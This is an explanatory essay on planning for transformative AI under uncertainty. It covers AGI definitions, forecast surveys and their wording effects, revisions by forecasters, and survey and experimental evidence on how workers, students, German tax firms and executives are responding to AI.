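# How individuals and organisations plan for transformative AI scenarios they cannot specify

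## What does it mean to plan for a future you cannot specify?

Planning for transformative AI means trying to make sensible long-term choices while AI changes within months and specialists disagree about where it leads. Most of these choices are ordinary, such as what to study, how much to save, whom to hire, which building to rent and what pensions to guarantee by law. Planners in energy, water and defence have faced long-term decisions under uncertainty for decades, and many of the methods people now apply to AI come from them.

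A student who starts a six-year medical degree in autumn 2027 will qualify in 2033 and then train for several more years in a speciality. By then, AI may do most of the diagnosis in hospitals, or hospitals may use it much as they do now and still be short of doctors. Nobody can tell the student which will happen, and the university will not hold the place until it becomes clear. Much can change during a degree of this length. A student who enrolled in autumn 2020 was in the third year when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had only just graduated when the company's president announced "the AGI era". Waiting a year would cost the student a year of a doctor's salary, and the future may be no clearer next autumn.

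### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its technical form. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by its effects and then listed three kinds of system that would probably qualify:

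- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition of that size.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at roughly what people cost.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

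A system can meet this standard while lacking many human abilities, but a tool that reorganises one office, or even one industry, falls far short of it. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, though definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them. AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so either could come without the other. For example, a major advance in AI surveillance might transform societies without general intelligence, or a laboratory might build AGI and keep it in-house for years.

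When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people disagreed about whether it was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). On the ARC Prize Foundation's test of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when it could carry its own reasoning from one step to the next. The foundation still declined to call the model AGI (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said AGI should match all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old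 can do and Astra cannot (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

None of them disputed the scores. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) read Brockman's remark as a claim that a historical period had begun, one that people would recognise only afterwards, whereas ARC Prize and Walsh were asking whether a system had passed a standard. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no generally accepted test for AGI, and no definition or threshold in Brockman's remark. Other researchers' dates for AGI differ by years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, is still waiting for a system that learns well from far less material.

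A plan to "retrain when AGI arrives" doesn't specify an event that anyone could act on. OpenAI and Microsoft once tied terms of their partnership to AGI, but Brockman now says the word is no longer a contractual trigger and calls it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

It is more useful to say which stage a forecast refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different stages. The later stages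 matter most for the medical student, since they include what hospitals will install and what regulators will let those systems do without a doctor's signature.

### Four ways of not knowing

**Known odds.** Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses, and long records show that one house in 500 catches fire each year. The insurer expects about 200 fires. It cannot predict which houses will burn, but it can confidently set a premium. This is a case of risk, meaning that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known.

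Sometimes a planner can list the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for their probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that much of business life lacks the records needed to calculate odds. For example, a planner deciding on long-lived energy infrastructure can list several possible figures for the share of homes burning hydrogen in 2040, but according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), there seems to be no reasonable way to say how likely each is.

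Many statisticians reject this category. They argue that anyone who would take a bet at some price has revealed a probability, however badly supported. Karnofsky took a position between the two camps. He thought transformative AI had many features of developments that are "nearly impossible to forecast", but still put its chance within 20 years at 10% or more. He held that figure with moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. Stating how firm an estimate is seems sensible, though it does not supply the missing records. A planner who copies only the "10%" leaves out how firm the estimate is, which is more important than the number itself.

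Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. The hydrogen paper uses the term for its own example of unknown odds. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes, as does RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*.

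How fast AI will change workplaces is a dispute of this kind. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, because factories had to be reorganised around electric motors. ChatGPT, however, reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both precedents. An analyst who models AI on electric motors will expect hospital staffing to change slowly, while one who models it on cloud software will expect it to change quickly. A new adoption figure may not settle their disagreement, because each analyst will interpret it using a different model.

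Unawareness means that some possible outcomes have not occurred to the planner at all. A newspaper publisher who signed a 20-year printing contract in 1985 could list recessions, strikes and rival papers as risks, but probably would not have thought of free websites taking the classified advertisements. The publisher therefore could not assign that outcome a probability, even an inaccurate one.

All four conditions apply to AI, but to different questions. A hospital that has run one scan-reading tool on 50,000 scans can count its mistakes and treat the next thousand scans as a matter of risk, until the supplier updates the tool or the patient population changes. The arrival date of AGI is at best a case of unknown odds, because there are no past arrivals to check anyone's forecasts against. Effects on jobs and institutions fall under deep uncertainty. Clearer definitions would resolve some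 of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. Nobody can demonstrate unawareness in advance, and the case for expecting it rests on precedent. Lempert and colleagues warn that factors hard to imagine from today's experience may come to dominate the long-term future.

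The common mistake is to use the insurer's method in the other three conditions too, choosing the most likely future and then finding the best plan for it. RAND calls this "predict-then-act". It works well for house fires, but for a medical career in 2033 it produces a plan that suits one guess and may fail if the future turns out slightly different.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen. One example is Karnofsky's estimate of "at least 10%" within 20 years, a period that ends in 2036. Forecasts help people decide how much effort a possibility deserves, and people can later use them to judge the forecaster. Published dates for AGI differ by decades, but some numbers are still useful. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power and investment help predict the near term.

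However, a health minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. People who accept the same forecast may also reasonably act differently. A government official and a venture capitalist can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a commercial gain outweighs a security risk.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners use it to test a plan, and they do not need to assign it a probability. For the student, one scenario might be that by 2034 AI reads nearly all scans, the law still requires a doctor's signature, and hospitals have halved their junior posts in radiology. The student can then ask whether the degree would still have been worth taking, and what would have made it more worthwhile. Defence planners prepare a response to a possible war over Taiwan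 without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AGI the same way.

A vivid scenario is risky because it can start to feel like a prediction. Lempert and colleagues say that any single story about the long-term future, or any small set of stories, is bound to be wrong.

A plan is a set of actions, each with a time and a person responsible for it. It is the only one of the three that changes anything. The student's plan might be to enrol, take the optional statistics courses, and keep debts low enough to leave after the third year.

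### How much foresight a choice needs

Not every decision deserves this effort. How much a decision deserves depends on how much money, time or standing it would take to reverse, and on the lead time, which is how long a preparation takes to start working after the decision to make it.

People can tolerate more error in decisions that cost less to reverse. Suppose a firm signs a ten-year lease at £200,000 a year, with no right to end it early or sublet. It has committed £2 million, and if it realises in year two that the lease was a mistake, it still owes the remaining rent. With a monthly software subscription, it commits only one month's fee at a time.

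Lead time sets how early the person must decide. Waiting for evidence is safe only if the warning comes at least as far ahead as the preparation takes:

warning time ≥ lead time

Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour and education policies can follow observed economic change, which leaves more time than there is for security measures. By the inequality above, that holds for a three-month retraining grant but is doubtful for medical school places. A government that funds more places only after a shortage of doctors appears in the statistics will wait another six years for the first extra graduates.

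Here are six everyday decisions sorted by the two properties. The entries are typical cases, and personal circumstances can move any of them.

| Decision | Cost of reversing it | Lead time | Foresight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to an AI tool by the month | Very low | Days | Almost none: try it and cancel |
| Build savings worth six months' spending | Low: the money remains usable | One to several years | Little about AI, but an early start |
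| Study for a trade qualification in the evenings | Low to moderate: fees and free time | Two to three years | Some, reviewed each year |
| Resign from a secure job | High if the post will not reopen | Weeks | Considerable, but the choice can often wait |
| Sign a ten-year office lease | High | A few months | Considerable: ten years of possible staffing |
| Begin a six-year medical degree | High, and it rises each year | Six years or more | The most |

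Savings are useful in so many futures that a household hardly needs a view on AI to start building them, but it can't build them in the month it loses an income. Resigning, by contrast, takes only weeks, and the job may never come back, so someone who suspects that their profession is in decline can usually wait another year to see what happens before leaving.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends heavily on personal circumstances. A nurse in a region short of nurses can resign and return, while a 58-year-old specialist in a shrinking field probably cannot. Large decisions can also be split into smaller ones with different deadlines. The medical student has to decide about the degree now, but AI may matter far more to the choice between radiology and psychiatry, which can wait until the early 2030s.

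## How far do forecasts narrow the range of AI futures?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027. A large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), did not give machines an even chance of being able to do every human job until 2116. The same survey gave 2047 for a question that sounds almost the same. A planner who collects forecasts will find dates all along this range, and needs to know which differences reflect real disagreement about AI.

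### What the main methods predict

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and "superforecasters", generalists with exceptional records on short-term questions. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the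 median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and superforecasters expect it in 2047. The median expert's forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same condition.

It is easy to quote the 2050 and forget the "if". Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century gives roughly:

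- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

This is only approximate, because it multiplies medians from separate questions, but it moves the even chance to somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Prediction platforms give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has to write criteria that somebody can check, and these are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. In real-money markets, a trader who bets correctly on 2045 waits 19 years to be paid, so few people trade on distant dates, and one wealthy participant can move the price.

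A third method starts from computing power. The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, often by comparison with the human brain, and then projects when the largest training runs will reach that amount:

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation used today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model estimated when training runs would use enough computation to produce transformative AI, and its median was about 2050. Analysts who later put newer trends into such models got dates around 2030. The results depend heavily on the inputs. The computation used in training runs has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. An estimate of the computation needed that is a thousand times too low makes the forecast about four years too early if growth continues at fivefold a year, but 26 years too early if growth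 slows to 30% a year. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors this large, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI.

### How wording moves the date

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two dates should be close because jobs consist of tasks, but the medians were 2047 and 2116. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes the same pattern in earlier rounds. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to deployment, which takes longer than building the technology. However, the question was about when machines could do the jobs, not when employers would use them. Perhaps respondents pictured specific jobs, such as judge or nanny, when asked about occupations, but thought about tasks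 more abstractly.

Smaller changes to the question also shift forecasts. The survey gave some people a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year. It gave others a year and asked for the probability. Both versions are about the same belief, but the answers of people given a year tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate such effects at 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For the medical student who starts in 2027, that is longer than the degree and several years of speciality training combined.

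The analysts also make choices after the answers come in. Each respondent supplies only three points, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve through each set of points and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The further a date lies from the years people answered about, the more the forecast for it depends on the shape of the curve.

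Even careful forecasters can misreport what they asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate what share of panellists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress, a different quantity. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the chance of a majority for "rapid" would be zero. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

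### Forecasts of growth and jobs

Economists expect large advances in AI but only modest changes in the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

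On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to a scenario in which AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories by 2030 and finish coding tasks that take a person five days. They gave another 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. They still expected little effect on growth, for reasons that included slow adoption, ageing populations and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

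In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 3.5% growth in 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%, with AI causing about half of the drop. AI specialists expect 5.3% growth in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

The median forecasts don't show how unsure the economists are. Their 80% ranges for annual growth in the rapid scenario run from 1% to 7%. An economy doubles in about 70 years at 1% growth and in about ten at 7%. A finance ministry planning pensions would need very different policies for these two growth rates, and a one-in-seven chance of the rapid scenario is too large for it to ignore.

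### Forecasters who changed their minds

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that follows AI from that year's systems to superhuman ones. By late 2025 he had moved his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. In August 2026 he gave an even chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that he and its other forecasters had all moved that date to 2027.

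Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, also changed predictions twice. In December 2024 Jurkovic expected AGI in three years, meaning AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. On 12 February 2026 Jurkovic moved the date to the end of 2029, because AI had had smaller effects in 2025 than expected, and on 17 November returned to about the end of 2027. A student who planned around Jurkovic's date alone would have had to revise the plan twice within a year.

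Both November revisions had the same main cause. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance, so they began looking for mistakes in their model.

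The new forecasts are a serious update, but a planner shouldn't count them as independent evidence, because both rely on METR's report about one company. Some of the news coverage that followed isn't independent evidence either. For example, Croxton (2026) reported on 19 November, in *I was seriously wrong*, that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The institute's panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 for a fairly similar standard. The gap is too wide for differences in definition to explain. The panel answered in the spring, before METR's report, and may give earlier dates next time.

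### Why nobody can score an AGI forecast yet

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days can check their calibration by seeing whether it rained on about 70 of them. AGI would arrive only once, and it hasn't yet arrived by any agreed standard.

AGI's arrival would not settle much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 60%, and it arrives in 2029. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if AGI arrives, and lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the second 0.4² = 0.16, but a better score on one event could easily be luck. People might also disagree about whether AGI had arrived, as they did over GPT-6 Astra. The institute avoids this problem by asking whether most of its panel will agree that it has, although the forecast then depends partly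 on who is on the panel.

Older predictions give little reason for confidence in forecasts. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 AI timelines, in work cited by Sarma and colleagues, and could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction, though the dataset was small.

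Forecasters have track records on shorter-term questions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-produced solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

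The company leaders forecast well over 18 months, but that is too short a test to justify trusting them from now on. Any forecaster who expected fast progress would have done well in that period, whether for good reasons or bad ones. A benchmark score is also much easier to define than a change in the labour market. The medical student can therefore learn little from the leaders' success about when hospitals will need fewer doctors.

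In a tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast risks from AI, pandemics and other threats. After months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the long-term risks from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Their short-term accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

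### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry later used "Moore's law" as a baseline for its technology roadmaps. The forecast came true partly because companies treated it as a target and planned their research and investment to meet it. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted.

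Forecasts of early AGI can help bring it about by attracting money and staff to AI companies. They can also prevent what they predict. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause. If governments take their advice, 2027 may pass without automated AI researchers. The forecast would then look wrong even if it had been right about what would have happened without a pause.

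A government has to consider how its forecasts might affect AI development. If a minister announces that AGI is coming in 2030, investors and rival states may change what they do. A household can usually ignore this effect, since its plans won't affect when AGI arrives.

### Which signals are more reliable

Sarma and colleagues rank six signals by robustness, which they judge by how consistent and independent each signal is. The ratings do not measure how well a signal predicts a particular date.

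| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | More computing power does not guarantee more capability |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can all be wrong together |
| Movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Continued scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data | Medium | The pattern may break if designs or training methods change |
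| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions have large effects |
| Forecasts of growth and employment | Low | The disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how quickly AI will spread |

The third "high" rating looks generous. Forecasts from surveys, platforms and models have all moved earlier since 2020, but many forecasters know each other and read the same news, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. Investment is not fully independent evidence either. The companies that spend the most on AI also tend to make the boldest predictions about it, and some may be spending mainly because they fear a competitor will develop transformative AI first.

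RAND discloses that it used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for most of its draft, although it recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The researchers found no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. Readers can easily check the ranking against the reasons given for it, so these concerns matter less here than they would for a new estimate.

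### Fast capability, slower adoption

METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When the institute surveyed its panel on 20 April 2026, the best system could handle tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

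Effects on work and the economy have been slower to appear. Sarma and colleagues cite research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found minimal effects on Denmark's labour market through early 2024. They also cite a METR trial in which experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Both findings are older than the systems METR measured in 2026, so they don't show what those systems can do for a business. The trial is still a good reason not to rely on users' estimates of how much AI helps them.

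AI adoption and revenue have grown faster than forecasters expected. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right that growth and employment would barely change by now, although RAND rates that kind of forecast as weak. However, it is usually safe to predict that a large economy will change little in 18 months.

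AI's small effects so far don't show how fast it will spread. Firms may still be paying to reorganise around it, as they once had to for electric motors, and may see the gains only later.

### What a planner can use

Forecast dates for AGI have moved much earlier since 2020, despite some reversals, so plans made in 2020 that are still in use are worth revisiting. The range of forecasts also provides cases to test a plan against. The medical student could check how the degree would turn out if AGI arrives in 2028, before the first clinical placement; in 2045, mid-career; or not before retirement. If the degree is worth taking in all three cases, the student doesn't need to choose between the forecasters.

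It also helps to know what they disagree about. Sarma and colleagues identify three main disputes:

- whether today's methods will lead to AGI with more computing power and data, or whether it needs new ideas
- how quickly AI will spread through the economy once it is capable enough
- how fast AI will improve once it does most AI research

Even the people closest to the work disagree about the third. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that progress would soon triple in speed, while superforecasters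 gave 8%.

Planners do not all need to follow the same dispute. A security agency has good reason to watch the third dispute, since a company could make rapid progress before outsiders notice. The second matters more to the medical student, who can follow it by tracking how many junior posts hospitals advertise and which tasks regulators let AI do alone. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to decide in advance which observations would lead them to reopen a plan.

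A single date is the least useful thing to take from a forecast. A student who plans a career around "AGI in 2030" has picked one year from a range that spans decades, and the forecaster who gave that date may revise it within months.

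## How do workers, employers and investors plan for AI now?

Many people have changed what they expect from AI, but fewer have changed their plans. In one survey, nearly half of US college students had thought seriously about switching subject because of AI, and about one in six had done so. When German employers learned how much of their clerks' work could be done by software, they raised their profit forecasts but didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss staff.

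Much of the evidence comes from surveys, in which people may describe intentions they never carry out. Enrolment records, job advertisements and bond prices show what people did, but not their reasons for doing it.

### Worried workers expect to save less

Economists usually expect people who fear losing income to save more, which they call precautionary saving. For example, a worker who thinks they may lose their job to AI in a year could save $300 a month and have $3,600 by then.

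In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (2026), Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied the employed members of a national online panel of about 1,300 household heads, surveyed in December 2024 and December 2025. Over that year, the share who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%, according to *Worker survey*, the Boston Fed's summary of the research. Sixty percent expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry.

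The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect this, after accounting for differences in income, recent saving and many other characteristics.

The most obvious explanation is that people need spare money to save. About 41% of workers in 2025 said they could not have afforded the same goods and services as the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of the others. When the economists added affordability to their analysis, the effect of worrying about AI became slightly smaller and less certain. The two problems also seemed to reinforce each other. Compared with workers who had neither problem, those who could afford less but weren't worried about AI were 13 percentage points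 more likely to expect to save less, and the difference was nearly twice as large for those with both problems.

Some worried workers may also have expected to lose their jobs too soon to build up precautionary savings, or may already have been too short of money to save.

The 8-point figure comes from a small group. If 10% of at most 1,300 people were worried, the 2025 wave included no more than about 130 worried workers, and the 2024 wave about half as many. Among the worried, men and people over 45 were especially likely to expect to save less, but those groups are smaller still. The question covered only saving less, so the answers can't show whether other worried workers planned to save more. The economists also counted saving separately from investing, so a worker who planned to buy shares instead of adding to a savings account might count as saving less. Nobody checked what the workers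 actually saved.

The finding is still worrying because a household needs a year or more to build a useful reserve, and the people in this survey who thought they might need one soonest were the least likely to be building it.

### Students are leaving computer science

In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 US college students. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 47% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing subject because of AI, as had 70% of those studying technology. According to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 16% said they had already changed for this reason, including 13% of students on bachelor's degrees and 19% of those on associate degrees, which usually take two years. Gallup recruited the students from a panel that people choose to join, so the percentages may not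 hold for students in general.

Enrolment records show a similar pattern. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that undergraduate computing enrolment fell by 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year colleges in spring 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment grew by 1.3%. Enrolment in engineering and the health professions grew significantly. Among students in the ten most popular fields, those in computer science were also the most likely to drop out. Of those who began a bachelor's degree in autumn 2024, 85% were still in college a year later, compared with 93% in engineering.

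These records don't show that AI caused the decline. A student who avoids computer science for fear of AI looks the same in the data as one who has heard that technology companies are hiring fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. The survey suggests that AI is at least part of the explanation.

It is unclear whether students are moving into safer fields. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study at one university, found that students were avoiding software engineering and web development, and saw AI research and quantum computing as more secure. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, before most of these students graduate. Students who choose the job that looks safest today are still planning for only one possible future.

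### German employers changed their forecasts but not their hiring

Surveys can't easily show whether a belief about AI causes a plan, because employers who expect more automation may differ from others in many ways. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, avoided this problem by changing employers' beliefs at random. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they contacted the tax advisors on Germany's official register, and 1,736 gave usable answers. Half of the firms had nine employees or fewer. The experiment had four steps:

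1. Each employer estimated what share of the core tasks of tax clerks, certified tax assistants, tax advisors and auditors software could already do.
2. A random three-quarters of the employers then saw expert estimates for some or all of these occupations beside their own. The rest saw only their own.
3. Everyone gave a second estimate, and answered questions about hiring, dismissals, profits, wages and training.
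4. The researchers matched the employers to job advertisements posted between April and August 2025.

The expert estimates came from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute lists the core tasks of each occupation and works out what percentage of them a computer could do with current technology. The result was 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors. Nearly all the employers had given lower figures, and for clerks 99.3% of them had. Those who saw all four expert figures raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

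The table shows how a change in belief of that size affected employers' plans.

| Outcome | Employers who saw no expert estimates | Effect of the change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to adopt AI tools | 71% | +9.4 points |
| Plan further staff training | 76% | About +5 points |
| Expected change in profit | +10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected change in wages | +6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No detectable effect |
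| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No detectable effect |
| Posted a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | No detectable effect |

The employers had good reasons to keep hiring despite what they had learned, even if they believed that software could do every task on a clerk's list. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in Germany. Some clients still bring a year's receipts in a shoebox and want to talk to a person about them. An official schedule also fixes the price of many services, so a firm whose clerks work faster can earn more by serving more clients.

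How far employers act on their beliefs about AI also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A firm that pays for an unnecessary training course loses the fee and a few days' work, but a firm that dismisses a clerk too early may not find another. The employers changed the plans they could change with little risk, which is reasonable when an estimate of what the technology can do doesn't cover when clients and regulators will accept it.

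Some employers may instead have simply repeated what they had just read, since stating a plan to adopt AI didn't commit them to anything. Brüll and colleagues partly tested this by offering a link to information about AI tools to employers who didn't know of any made for tax work. The expert estimates raised the share who clicked by 2.4 percentage points, from 81%. Clicking goes further than stating a plan, but it takes very little effort.

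The evidence on vacancies is also weaker than it looks. So few employers advertised that the result is compatible with anything from a 15% fall in the chance of posting a vacancy to a 38% rise. The advertisements cover only four months, and the usable answers came from about 2% of the email addresses the researchers wrote to. The experiment shows fairly clearly that employers didn't respond with widespread dismissals, but it can't rule out a modest slowdown in hiring.

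### Executives expect small changes within three years

Executives in other industries expect AI to reduce employment, but only slightly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. The executives' average forecast for the next three years was 1.4% higher productivity and 0.7% lower employment, or seven fewer jobs in a firm of 1,000 people.

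The average combines many firms that expect no effect with a few that expect a large one. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the same study, reports that roughly 60% of firms expect no effect over the next three years, while around 5% expect a negative effect of more than 5%.

Workers and their managers also disagree about whether AI will add or cut jobs. US executives expect it to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2%, while US employees expect a 0.5% increase, according to AI News. In the UK, about two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from slower hiring. If the executives are right, job applicants will be the most affected, and many current employees may never be made redundant.

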